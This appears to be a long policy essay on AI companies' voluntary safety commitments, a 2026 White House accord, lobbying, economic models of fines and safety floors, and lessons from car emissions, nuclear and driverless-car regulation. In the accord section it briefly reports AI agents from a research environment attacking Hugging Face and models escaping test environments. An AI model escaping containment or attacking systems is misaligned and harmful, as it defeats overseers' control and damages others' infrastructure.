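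The best example of a written policy changing what a company built came in May 2025, when Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards. To comply with its own rules, it built classifiers, programs that screen users' questions and the model's answers and block material that could help with chemical or biological weapons. It did this without proof that its models were over the threshold. But the burden was bearable. Anthropic says the safeguards came at "reasonable costs to the operation of the company", and it had narrowed the security half of the standard that same month. Some competitors have since added similar classifiers.

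In September 2026 the heads of the largest developers went further in their public statements. On 12 September, days after an Anthropic employee resigned over safety, the company's head, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a global slowdown. *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) quotes him as saying that companies must pace their progress "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed on social media. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest developers took nine hours to endorse a slower pace.

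Investors took the CEOs' calls for a slowdown seriously enough to sell, and AI shares fell when markets opened the following week (Sunil, 2026, *AI stocks fall after CEOs unite behind calls for slowdown*). *Musk And Altman Back Amodei's AI Slowdown Call* (Scott, 2026) reports that chip stocks fell 5.9% in a single session. Share prices were vulnerable to such news because, according to Digital Journal's *Slow the AI race?* (2026), optimism about AI was the main reason they had stayed so high through a war and an energy shock.

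The fall suggests that investors saw some chance of a real slowdown. It is weaker evidence of how much the speakers were willing to lose, because the companies that sell them chips bore much of the loss. The chief executive of Nvidia, the largest of these, publicly disagreed with Amodei, and Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026) quotes the advice to "run as fast as you can". Anthropic had not yet sold shares to the public but was about to, so it had something to lose if investors became gloomier.

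Amodei called for everyone to slow down, with independent auditors and international cooperation on rules. None of the four men promised to slow down alone.

### The White House Accord

Two weeks later the companies made a new set of promises. On 29 September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now develops AI as well as rockets, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of control that each company should set up:

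1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training as well as after release. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An external auditor or evaluator makes an independent assessment of the controls.
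4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone above and oversees the repairs.

Because the Accord covers training, it addresses a danger that product safety rules would miss. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July came from a research environment, and Mascellino notes that Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed cases in which models got beyond their test environments. The Accord would also provide a genuinely independent audit, which the Future of Life Institute sometimes found lacking in companies' frameworks.

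The Accord's weakness is enforcement. It creates no regulatory requirements, and The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) reports that it states no consequences for a company that ignores it. Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves, but The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon* reports that he was also considering a ten-person board to police AI safety.

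The Accord originally had no dates. The signatories agreed on some when they met the administration's AI task force on 3 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. It is to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The wording is softer for the board committee, which the companies "will aim to" have meet by the end of January to review compliance, according to the White House, as quoted in the Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

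These deadlines are a clear improvement on 2023. Anyone will be able to tell in January whether OpenAI has hired an auditor, but it will be much harder to tell whether the audit is any good. The company picks the auditor, the findings go to the company's own board, and Stan observes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Wang and colleagues recommended that companies publish what they did about each commitment within months of making it. The White House has shown little interest in such openness. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that the administration planned to keep secret even its framework for vetting frontier models before release, which is also voluntary.

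The Accord also covers only the six companies that signed it, so it does little to reassure a signatory that worries about being undercut. Microsoft attended the August meeting about vetting but did not sign. DeepSeek and Mistral, two of the three companies with failing grades, did not sign either.

### Money for and against regulation

AI companies and their investors make voluntary promises, but they also spend money to influence the laws that might replace those promises. In August 2025 a16z and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a group of political committees that began with more than $100 million in commitments. It favours one national framework and opposes what it regards as a patchwork of restrictive state laws. Brockman, who later signed the Accord for OpenAI, contributed personally rather than on the company's behalf. In September 2025 Meta started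 its own political committee for state elections, with tens of millions of dollars.

Anthropic funded the other side, giving $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger AI safeguards. At that stage, Leading the Future alone had at least five times that amount behind it. These are early figures, not final totals, because the campaign lasted until the November 2026 elections.

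A company can oppose a particular law without opposing safety, and it can reasonably prefer one federal rule to fifty state ones. But it should then be judged by whether it works for a federal rule with any force. The Future of Life Institute concludes that reassuring public statements by the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI do not match their companies' commercial conduct and stance on legislation. It advises OpenAI and Google DeepMind to bring their policy positions into line with their stated commitments. Since the institute stopped collecting evidence for its index in June, OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53, and Anthropic has circulated a draft federal bill.

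### Sincere concern or commercial advantage?

The companies may be sincerely worried and trapped in a race, or they may talk about safety when it helps them commercially and drop it when it gets expensive. Much of the evidence fits both readings. A worried company in a race would want everyone to slow down but refuse to do so alone. A cynical company would do the same if it wanted to save on computing costs, keep its place near the front and look responsible before selling shares. Support for regulation is also ambiguous, because a large developer can absorb compliance costs that might put a small one out of business.

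Cases where safety conflicted with profit are more informative. Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude in 2022 is hard to explain as a commercial tactic. Its $20 million is also fairly good evidence of concern, since it supported rules that would bind Anthropic itself and made the company powerful enemies. But before the most expensive safeguards came due, Anthropic dropped its unconditional commitment to pause. It said the timing was deliberate, to "restructure the RSP before we reach these higher levels". Four companies changed their minds about military customers. And when all the major developers said that progress was too fast, none made an individual commitment that would have sacrificed its competitive position.

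Some companies are probably concerned about safety and take precautions until those precautions threaten their place in the race. This concern is stronger at Anthropic than at xAI, where the index's reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. Nvidia's signature on the Accord is weak evidence of anything, because its main business is selling chips to the other companies.

AI companies' record on voluntary safety affects how strict a law would need to be. If a developer wants to be careful and its only fear is that rivals will undercut it, a rule that covers all its serious rivals may be enough, even with modest penalties. A developer that cares only about profit will comply when breaking the rule costs more than it saves, which requires inspectors and large fines. Regulators can't reliably tell the two kinds apart, and a company's leadership can change, so they would be unwise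 to write a rule that works only on developers that want to be careful.

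## How does a binding rule change a company's choice, and can it backfire?

A company that cares only about profit obeys a safety rule when breaking it would cost more than it saved. Let *B* be what the company gains by breaking the rule, *q* the chance that the regulator catches it, and *F* the fine. The company complies if

*q* × *F* > *B*.

The left side is the expected penalty. A hypothetical developer has a turnover of $10 billion a year and must by law run a month of safety tests before each release. If it skipped the tests and released a month early, it would make an extra $50 million, and the regulator would have a 50% chance of finding out.

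| | Fixed fine of $1 million | Fine of 3% of turnover |
|---|---|---|
| Fine if caught | $1 million | $300 million |
| Expected penalty | $0.5 million | $150 million |
| Gain from early release | $50 million | $50 million |
| Expected result of breaking the rule | $49.5 million gain | $100 million loss |

The fixed fine would fail even if the regulator caught every violation. Charging it for each day the tests are missing would bring the total to only about $30 million. The percentage fine works if the chance of being caught is above one in six.

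Percentage fines deter young companies less, because their turnover can be small compared with what investors think they are worth. For a developer with a turnover of $100 million, a 3% fine is only $3 million. If a month's lead helped it to raise money on terms worth an extra $20 million, the developer would break the rule even if it was certain to be caught. Lawmakers can deal with this by setting the maximum fine at a large fixed sum or a percentage of turnover, whichever is higher.

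The chance of being caught also varies with the rule. Anyone can see that a developer hasn't published a report, but few outsiders would know that it had skipped tests on a model it uses only internally. If the chance of detection were 5%, the expected penalty under the percentage fine would fall to $15 million, and skipping the tests would again be the more profitable choice.

Companies can also follow the wording of a rule without serving its purpose. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) argues that high compliance costs give companies a reason to avoid as much of the EU AI Act as they can, and that heavy fines push them to do so within the letter of the law. The developer in the example might spend the month on tests it already knows its model will pass.

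### Rules that bind rivals too

A rule also changes what a company can expect from its competitors. Suppose two developers would each make $100 million from a new model. Testing costs $10 million. Each untested release costs each developer $15 million in expected damage to the industry's reputation. If only one developer tests, it loses $50 million in sales and investor confidence because it releases late, and the other gains $20 million. The table gives one developer's profit.

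| | Rival tests | Rival skips tests |
|---|---|---|
| Developer tests | $90 million | $25 million |
| Developer skips tests | $105 million | $70 million |

Skipping the tests is more profitable whatever the rival does. Both companies therefore skip them, and each makes $70 million instead of the $90 million it would have made if both had tested. A mutual promise to test wouldn't help, because each would gain by breaking it. Economists call a safety floor that applies to both companies a commitment device, meaning something that makes a promise reliable.

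The penalty needed to enforce the floor depends on what each developer expects the other to do. An expected penalty just above $15 million is enough if a developer expects its rival to test, but it has to exceed $45 million if the developer expects its rival to skip testing. A regulator that visibly enforces the rule against the least careful company can therefore deter the rest with smaller fines.

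The developers gain from the law in this example only because untested releases hurt them both. If the damage fell entirely on the public, each would make $100 million without testing and $90 million with it. Both would then have a commercial reason to oppose the law, even if its benefits to the public far exceeded its costs.

### How a weak floor can make products less safe

Companies in an AI supply chain also react to each other, and a badly placed rule can make the reaction worse. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows this with a model of one provider and one deploying firm. The provider builds a general-purpose AI model with safety level *x*, and the deploying firm adapts it and raises the safety of the finished product to *y*. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies share the revenue in proportions they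 agreed on beforehand.

Suppose that each unit of safety brings in revenue of 2, which they share equally, so each receives *y*. The cost of each company's work is the square of the safety it adds. Their profits are then:

- provider: *y* − *x*²
- deploying firm: *y* − (*y* − *x*)²

With no rule, the deploying firm, which moves last, adds 0.5 to the provider's safety level *x*. It stops there because an extra unit of safety earns it 1, while the marginal cost is 2(*y* − *x*), where *y* is the final safety level. The provider foresees this and expects a profit of *x* + 0.5 − *x*², which is highest at *x* = 0.5. The final safety level is therefore 1.0, and each company earns 1.0 − 0.25 = 0.75.

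**A floor of 0.8 on the deploying firm.** This floor is below the safety level of 1.0 that the market was already supplying, yet it reduces safety to 0.8. If the provider invested nothing, the deploying firm would stop at 0.5 without the law, but the law makes it go on to 0.8. This costs it 0.8² = 0.64 and brings in 0.8, so it still earns 0.16 and stays in business. The provider receives 0.8 and spends nothing, which is better than the 0.75 it earned before, so it stops investing.

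**A second floor, of 0.5 on the provider,** makes it illegal for the provider to invest nothing. The provider invests 0.5, the deploying firm adds its usual 0.5, and safety returns to 1.0. A much lower floor would also work. With a floor of about 0.23, relying on the deploying firm to reach 0.8 would earn the provider slightly less than the 0.75 it earns by investing 0.5, so it would invest 0.5 again.

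| Rule | Provider adds | Deploying firm adds | Final safety | Provider's profit | Deploying firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Floor of 0.8 on the deploying firm | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| The same, plus 0.5 on the provider | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Floors of 2.0 on the deploying firm and 1.0 on the provider | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

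In the last row, stricter floors on both companies double the level of safety and raise both profits by a third. The companies couldn't reach this result on their own, because each pays the full cost of its own work but receives only half the revenue from it. Even if they agreed to do more, the deploying firm would gain by cutting its contribution once the provider had finished. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why companies sometimes ask for regulation. But the commitment device they describe works between a provider and its customer, not between rival providers.

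In the example, a floor on the deploying firm reduces safety if it falls between 0.75 and 1.0. A lower floor changes nothing, and a floor of 1.0 or more cannot reduce safety unless it is so strict that the companies give up. Laufer and colleagues proved that some harmful range exists however the two companies divide the revenue, as long as each gets part of it. The range widens as the provider's share grows. It runs from 0.9 to 1.0 when the provider gets a fifth of the revenue, and starts at about 0.61 when the provider gets four fifths.

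A floor on the deploying firm alone can also be unfair to it. A floor of 1.2 does raise safety to 1.2, but the provider contributes only about 0.1, just enough to keep the deploying firm from quitting, and the deploying firm earns nothing. Laufer and colleagues found a similar result in numerical examples where both companies could also invest in performance. With a rule on the deploying firm only, the provider invested in performance and left safety to the deploying firm.

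### Why another model finds no backfiring

Tsoy finds that safety floors do not reduce safety in the market of competing travel agencies that share one provider. Suppose each agency wants its chatbot to have safety training worth 100 of the agency's own examples. The provider has trained on 2,500 general examples, which are worth 50 to an agency, so each agency adds another 50. Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement, and treats an audit of the provider's model as a way to enforce a floor on its training. The effects of different rules are then as follows:

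- A floor of 80 on the finished chatbot changes nothing, because the agencies already reach 100.
- A floor of 120 on the finished chatbot makes each agency add 70, while the provider carries on as before.
- A floor of 3,600 examples on the provider raises its contribution to 60. The agencies cut theirs to 40, so the chatbot is no safer, but they duplicate less of each other's work.
- A floor of 14,400 examples on the provider raises its contribution to 120. The agencies add nothing, and the chatbot is safer.

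Fines for accidents and subsidies for the agencies' own training both raise the total amount of training the agencies aim for. A subsidy to the provider makes the chatbot safer only if the agencies have stopped adding their own training. Otherwise, it reduces duplicated work.

The models differ mostly because of two assumptions. In the example from Laufer and colleagues, the deploying firm adds 0.5 to whatever it receives. Without a rule, a provider that does less on safety therefore has a less safe product and earns less revenue. With a floor, the deploying firm has to make up the shortfall, so the provider avoids that loss. Tsoy's agencies aim for a fixed total, so they would make up the shortfall with or without a rule.

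The models also differ in when the companies agree on a price. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the companies divide the revenue before the provider builds anything, so the provider doesn't pay for the extra work it leaves to its customer. In Tsoy's, the provider bargains over its fee after the AI model is built, and an agency facing a lot of extra work will offer less.

This difference in timing can be enough to prevent backfiring. Suppose the two companies in the worked example bargained over a flat fee after the provider had finished investing, and split the deal's value at that point equally. Without any rule, the provider would invest 0.5 and the deploying firm would add 1.0, for a final level of 1.5. Imposing a floor below 1.5 on the deploying firm would not change these choices, because a provider that invested less would lose more in fees than it saved.

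Competition is probably less important than the other two assumptions, although Tsoy attributes the lack of backfiring partly to modelling it directly. In Tsoy's formulas, competition changes how much training the agencies aim for but not how they top it up.

Real providers mostly set prices after training a model, which favours Tsoy's version. But customers will pay extra for a model that saves them safety work only if they can tell it is safer. Rules on deploying firms alone are therefore most likely to backfire for kinds of safety that those firms can't check. Setting a minimum safety standard for providers as well would guard against this, and the standard need not be strict to work.

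Even in Tsoy's model, a regulator can reduce safety by imposing new liability on a provider for accidents that training can't prevent. The extra cost makes the whole business less profitable, so the companies have less to gain from making it safer. If a regulator merely moves existing liability from the agencies to the provider, safety stays the same and the provider charges higher fees.

Neither model covers precautions that bring in no revenue. A rule can backfire only if the provider already invests in safety because safety brings in revenue. A weak rule on containing internal prototypes might therefore be useless, but companies have little commercial incentive to contain them that the rule could undermine.

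### What compliance costs

Critics of AI regulation argue that compliance takes money away from innovation and can put a startup out of business. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes this objection and argues against it. Experience in other fields shows that the burden can be serious. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) cites an estimate that an average firm spends 1.34% of its labour costs on regulatory tasks. It also cites a finding that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, drove about a third of available apps out of Google's app store and cut the benefit that consumers got from apps by about a third.

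The GDPR applies to tiny app makers as well as large companies, while rules for frontier models cover far fewer developers with far more money. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) gives the most detailed estimate of what those developers would pay to comply. It covers the European Parliament's draft rules for general-purpose models, which were stricter than the alternatives then under negotiation. The estimate assumes five extra staff on San Francisco salaries for at least three months, an outside evaluation, technical documentation and a quality management system.

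| Computing operations used in training | Total investment in the model | Compliance cost | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | €61 million | about €0.8 million | 1.34% |
| 10²⁵ | €234 million | about €1 million | 0.42% |
| 10²⁶ | €1,993 million | about €1.4 million | 0.07% |

The Future Society was campaigning for stricter rules and described its figures as preliminary. The figures also leave out what might be the largest cost, a delayed release. In the invented example of the developer that skipped its tests, a month's delay cost $50 million, about thirty times the compliance cost for the largest model in the table.

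Other estimates are much higher. *Red Teaming AI Policy* puts the cost of complying with the AI Act at up to €400,000 for some systems, or as much as 17% of development costs. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) traces the 17% to a 2021 estimate, made three years before the EU adopted the Act. Much of the cost is fixed, which helps reconcile the high and low percentages. A bill of €400,000 would be 17% of the cost of a €2.4 million system but only 0.02% of the cost of a €2 billion model.

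The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) said there were "no reliable calculations" of what the AI Act costs businesses, because most of the Act did not yet apply. The Commission's original assessment had estimated a maximum of around €10,000 for a company that provides a high-risk system and follows standard business procedures, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification in some cases.

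The Commission also surveyed companies that had promised to comply early, and received 44 responses. Three quarters of those who answered a question about difficulties mentioned ambiguous requirements and a lack of guidance. A fifth of those asked about costs expected to pay at least 80% more if the EU provided no technical standards or similar tools to show them how to comply. The survey is too small to give a reliable average, but it suggests that lawmakers can reduce costs considerably by clarifying a rule without weakening it.

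Very strict rules can also slow or stop the adoption of useful AI, as in Tsoy's model. In the example based on Laufer and colleagues, no product appears if the floor on the deploying firm is above 4. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British policy, warns that overly strict and broad rules in the UK might deny people there the benefits of AI without significantly reducing global risk. It still favours specific duties for frontier developers, because doing nothing would leave the country with few tools to protect itself.

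The objection is stronger for ordinary products than for dangerous models. If a minimum standard keeps a helpful translation tool off the market, the public loses the tool and gains little. If it delays a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, the delay is part of the benefit. This is a reason to reserve the most expensive duties for a few models and keep duties on ordinary uses light.

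### Do rules protect large incumbents?

Fixed costs are a bigger burden for small companies, which is one reason a large developer may support regulation. According to The Future Society's figures, compliance costs are almost twenty times as large a share of investment for the smallest model as for the largest. Brundage's *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* discusses a set of commitments that developers can use to comply with the AI Act. He considered even the most intensive requirements mostly feasible for big companies, but did not think their feasibility settled whether the draft was good.

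Regulations usually exempt smaller developers by setting a threshold. The AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and California's SB 53 uses 10²⁶ to define a frontier model. O'Keefe and Frazier explain that training with 10²⁶ operations cost roughly $100 million in 2023, so any company doing it had plenty of money. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes raising the threshold over time so that it continues to cover only a few systems.

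Computing power is an imperfect measure of both wealth and danger. As it gets cheaper, smaller companies will cross a fixed threshold. An earlier Californian bill, which the governor vetoed, tried to prevent this by covering only models that had also cost more than $100 million to train. Newer models that use more computing power to answer a question have weakened the link between the computing power used in training and capability, so some proposals would instead select companies by their total spending on AI research or computing. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) treats any useful threshold as a compromise between what lawmakers want to capture and what they can measure.

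Exemptions also weaken the common floor, because the leaders again have a reason to cut corners if a small company can release an untested model that competes with theirs. A threshold should therefore follow a model's capabilities as closely as possible, and should not exempt a company merely because it is new. The conflict is modest now because few companies can afford to train a leading model, but it would become much sharper if small companies could build equally dangerous models cheaply.

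Regulators can lighten a small company's duties instead of exempting it entirely. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending some of the AI Act's concessions for small companies, including simpler technical documentation and special consideration in setting fines, to somewhat larger ones. Lighter duties suit firms that deploy AI in ordinary products. They make less sense for a test of whether a model would help someone build weapons, because the danger comes from the model, however few employees its developer has. Public money or free testing by a government institute would reduce the burden on a new company without lowering the standard.

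AI may make compliance cheaper. O'Keefe and Frazier, who say they are generally on opposite sides of the debate over regulation, expect AI systems to take over much of the work of testing models, monitoring incidents and writing reports. Small companies would benefit most, because they could buy cheaply what large ones now get from compliance departments. O'Keefe and Frazier propose "automatability triggers", clauses that would bring a rule into force only when AI can do enough of the compliance work to push its cost below a set level.

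A trigger of this kind would suit reporting duties whose main cost is staff time. It would work poorly for precautions such as guarding a data centre, which AI agents can't do from a computer, or holding back a release, where the cost is mostly lost sales. Rules requiring such precautions might never take effect, or might do so only after the models they were meant to control had been in use for years.

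## Has regulation made other industries adopt safer technology?

Cleaning car exhaust in the 1960s posed much the same problem as the AI precautions that customers won't pay for. *Regulating Untaxable Externalities* (Jacobsen, Sallee and colleagues) recounts that by 1959 engineers could clean exhaust fumes by passing them over a catalyst, which turns pollutants into harmless gases. But carmakers had little commercial reason to develop the idea. *Environmental regulation and technological development in the U.S. auto industry* (Johnson, 2016) quotes an engineering professor who argued in 1970 that buyers would not voluntarily pay extra for emissions control, even if society needed it.

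### The Clean Air Act and the catalytic converter

The first federal law on car emissions, in 1965, required only what existing technology could achieve, and progress was slow. According to a federal appeals court ruling, *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (D.C. Cir. 1973), the Justice Department sued the four largest carmakers in 1969 for conspiring to delay emission controls. That year Chrysler's head of emission control gave a paper titled "We've done the job". He put the cost of developing further controls at $10 billion and questioned whether exhaust was much of a health problem, according to Johnson.

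Congress responded in 1970 with a technology-forcing rule. Cars had to emit 90% less carbon monoxide and unburned fuel (hydrocarbons) by the 1975 model year, and 90% less nitrogen oxides by 1976. The law set limits in grams per mile and let manufacturers choose how to meet them. It also let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) grant a one-year delay if a company had tried in good faith to meet the limits but the technology was still not available.

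The carmakers soon asked for the delay. The EPA gathered results from 500 test cars, 116 of them run by companies that made catalysts and other control devices. Only one car met the 1975 limits, and none had been driven the 50,000 miles for which cars had to meet them. William Ruckelshaus, who ran the EPA, refused the delay because he thought manufacturers still had time to improve the technology. The court agreed that he could rely on a forecast but told him to give better evidence for it. It also thought that wrongly refusing a delay would be riskier than wrongly granting one, since 28% of workers outside farming depended on the car industry.

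Ruckelshaus then granted the one-year delay on conditions, which the Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension* (1973) reproduces. The limits would be strict enough to require catalysts in California, which bought about a tenth of the country's new cars, and looser elsewhere. Manufacturers had warned that fitting an unfamiliar device to every car at once could halt production, and starting with California gave them a year to learn on a smaller scale. Ford and General Motors had themselves said that a limited introduction was feasible.

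More delays followed. The White House (1975) warned that the new converters produced sulphuric acid in amounts that could endanger public health, and in 1977 Congress postponed the full limits again. The table compares the original targets (Lee, Hounshell and Veloso 2007, *Innovation and Technology Policy*) with the limits that applied to passenger cars (Jacobsen and colleagues), in grams per mile.

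| Pollutant | Before controls | Original target | Limit in 1975 | Model year when the limit reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 8.2 | 0.41 by 1975 | 1.5 | 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 90 | 3.4 by 1975 | 15 | 1981 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 3.4 | 0.4 by 1976 | 3.1 | 1994 |

Manufacturers fitted catalytic converters to meet the law's 1975 limits, which had been weakened but were still more than 80% below uncontrolled levels for two of the three pollutants. An observer in 1977 could still reasonably have called the law a disappointment. Resources' *Clean Air Amendments of 1977* describes missed standards, postponed deadlines and enforcement held up in the courts.

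Jacobsen and colleagues found that new American cars emit over 99% less of all three pollutants per mile than they did before regulation. They separated the effect of the law from ordinary technical progress by comparing California's limits with the federal ones, and limits across pollutants, vehicle types and model years. They concluded that the standards caused between half and all of the decline. Customer demand probably caused little of it, because few customers know how much their car pollutes. For the standards phased in from 2004, the benefits to society were 10 to 15 times the costs.

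To enforce its pollution limits, the EPA required every model to pass the same test, which fixed the fuel and the car's speed at each second for about 30 minutes. It also checked cars after years of use, and manufacturers had to recall those that failed. Between 1975 and 2008 manufacturers recalled 80 million vehicles, about 16% of those sold, although some recalls were for minor matters. Because recalls are expensive and nobody can predict exactly how a car will age, manufacturers usually aimed for emissions well below the limit. A serious weakness was that software could detect the test. Volkswagen wrote software that did this and turned the pollution controls on fully only during the test, which eventually cost the company $22 billion.

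A rule on airbags had much less success with the same carmakers in the same years. The government ordered automatic crash protection for front seats by July 1973 and for all seats by July 1974, but the programme repeatedly stalled and restarted. One explanation, which Lee and colleagues take from earlier research, is that the road safety agency could postpone its own deadlines, whereas the EPA needed Congress to approve long delays. Carmakers therefore had more to gain from resisting the road safety agency than the EPA. Lee and colleagues think this explanation leaves out how complex the devices were and how much carmakers depended on suppliers to develop them. Both explanations are plausible, and lawmakers can address the first by making deadlines hard for a regulator to move.

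### Do strict rules pay for themselves?

The economist Michael Porter argued that strict environmental rules can lead companies to invent more, and that the inventions can leave those companies better off despite the cost of complying. These two claims are known as the Porter hypothesis.

The evidence for the first claim is fairly strong. In *Linking induced technological change, and environmental regulation*, Lee, Veloso and Hounshell (2011) examined patents on emission controls under the American limits set between 1970 and 1998, and found that carmakers and their suppliers innovated. Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell (2005), in *Regulation as the Mother of Innovation*, studied equipment that removes sulphur dioxide from power plant fumes. They found that regulation stimulated invention more than public research money, and that companies began inventing when they only expected a rule.

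The second claim is harder to establish. Lee, Veloso and Hounshell (2007) found that American carmakers became more innovative relative to their foreign rivals, but an original patent can still lose money. There have been individual successes. After regulators banned certain ozone-destroying gases from spray cans, manufacturers developed new pumps that were cheaper than the old system. Pollution controls in cars needed sensors and computers, and Johnson credits these with making cars more reliable, a benefit almost nobody had planned. Reviews of the wider research have generally found good support for the first claim and mixed support for the second.

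A case for regulating AI does not depend on regulation being profitable for AI companies. The law on car emissions would have been worthwhile even if carmakers had lost money on every catalytic converter, because the public gained much more from cleaner air than carmakers would have lost. For AI, it matters more whether regulation can make companies invent safer technology, because nobody yet knows how to make some of the safeguards that a strict law might demand.

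### Nuclear operators that police each other

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year, the companies that ran American nuclear plants had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another, though no law required it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* says the companies supported INPO because they recognized that any one operator's actions affected all of them.

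The Price-Anderson Act makes part of that shared interest financial. Each site has $500 million of ordinary insurance. If an accident costs more than that, every operator in the country contributes up to $158 million per reactor it owns, and the NRC's *Nuclear Insurance* puts this second fund at about $15 billion. A company with ten reactors could therefore owe about $1.6 billion for an accident at another company's plant. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) says annual payments are limited to $24.7 million per reactor, so paying the full amount would take more than six years. The industry owes nothing beyond the two funds and a small surcharge, and Congress would have to decide what to do about any remaining damage.

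Devanney, a blogger who is very critical of the federal regulator, argues that this "suicide pact" led the operators to create INPO. The pact probably helped, but the payments operators could have faced were far smaller in 1979 than they are now. Fear that another accident would turn the public and the government against nuclear power may have mattered more.

INPO had to gain its power gradually. According to slides published by CSIS, a US research institute, some members challenged it during its first five years, and senior executives responded by giving it more authority. Its reports are confidential, but it can take a complaint to a company's board, and its pressure can lead to a shutdown. Its ratings also affect insurance premiums, and Devanney thinks a plant outside INPO would find insurance nearly impossible to get. By the time of the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, INPO was inspecting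 104 reactors at 66 sites every two years, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*.

It is less clear how much safer INPO made the plants. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* credits it with a key role in improving safety and reliability but gives no figures. No American nuclear accident, including Three Mile Island, has caused public damage above the first layer of insurance, but that was also true before INPO existed. The case for INPO therefore rests mostly on the judgment of people who know the industry.

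Several conditions helped INPO. Operators needed the government's permission to run a reactor, and most sold electricity in separate territories, so they could share safety information without helping a competitor. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* stresses that peer inspection supplemented strong government regulation. Without that supervision, cooperation can turn into conspiracy, as it allegedly did among carmakers.

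The oil industry shows that a company can reduce common injuries without preventing catastrophic accidents. BP reported that its injury rates and spills had fallen by about 75% since 1999. In the same period, an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people, and in 2010 the Deepwater Horizon disaster killed 11. The Oil Spill Commission's *Changing Business as Usual* cites investigators who found that BP measured and rewarded personal safety, such as avoiding falls and sprains, but neglected the equipment and procedures that prevent explosions.

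### When rules keep old technology in use

The successful car standards also encouraged people to keep older, more polluting cars. Stricter limits make new cars more expensive to build, which raises the value of used cars, so owners repair them instead of scrapping them. Economists call this the Gruenspecht effect. Most of the pollution that American cars emit in a given year comes from vehicles more than 10 to 15 years old, which the stricter limits barely cover. Many states make the problem worse by charging higher registration fees for newer, cleaner cars.

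Jacobsen and colleagues used a model of the car market to compare ways of reducing pollution. Introducing the standards of the 2000s a year earlier would have been worth $20 billion to $30 billion to society. Changing annual registration fees to reflect each vehicle's pollution would have been worth about $300 billion, mostly because people would have scrapped their oldest cars. Charging the same fees only on new cars would have done net harm, because people would have kept their old cars longer.

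Exemptions for old equipment can be deadly. The unit that exploded at Texas City dated from the 1950s, and many other companies had removed theirs long before. BP considered replacing it in 2002, after several serious leaks, but decided against it, partly because of the cost and partly because an exemption in federal air pollution rules let it keep the unit.

Rules that prescribe a particular device can also hold back technology, because a company that has installed the device has little reason to look for a better one. The Clean Air Act mostly avoided this by specifying a result, and Ruckelshaus expected two Japanese manufacturers, Honda and Toyo Kogyo, to meet the limits with new engines that needed no catalyst. But if only one device is ready in time, as the catalyst was for most manufacturers, a limit on results can come close to prescribing that device.

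Some of this applies to AI. If a law required testing only for new models, firms that deploy AI might keep using an older model that makes more mistakes. The effect should be weaker for catastrophic risk. Old cars are the most dangerous ones to keep, whereas older models are usually less capable and so less useful to someone building a weapon.

### Permits for driverless cars

Driverless taxis are the closest example of strict regulation of AI itself. In California, a company needs permits from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to test them and to carry the public, and the DMV can restrict or withdraw those permits.

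The California DMV used this power in 2023 against Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company. That October, a Cruise car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. Three weeks later the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because it concluded that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise halted its driverless service nationwide, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the taxi business.

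Waymo, the largest operator, has a much better record. In the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, which Fortune reported in November 2026, its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. This is strong evidence that the cars are safer on average. It doesn't show how much of the improvement is due to the permit system, because Waymo already had a strong commercial reason to avoid injuring its passengers.

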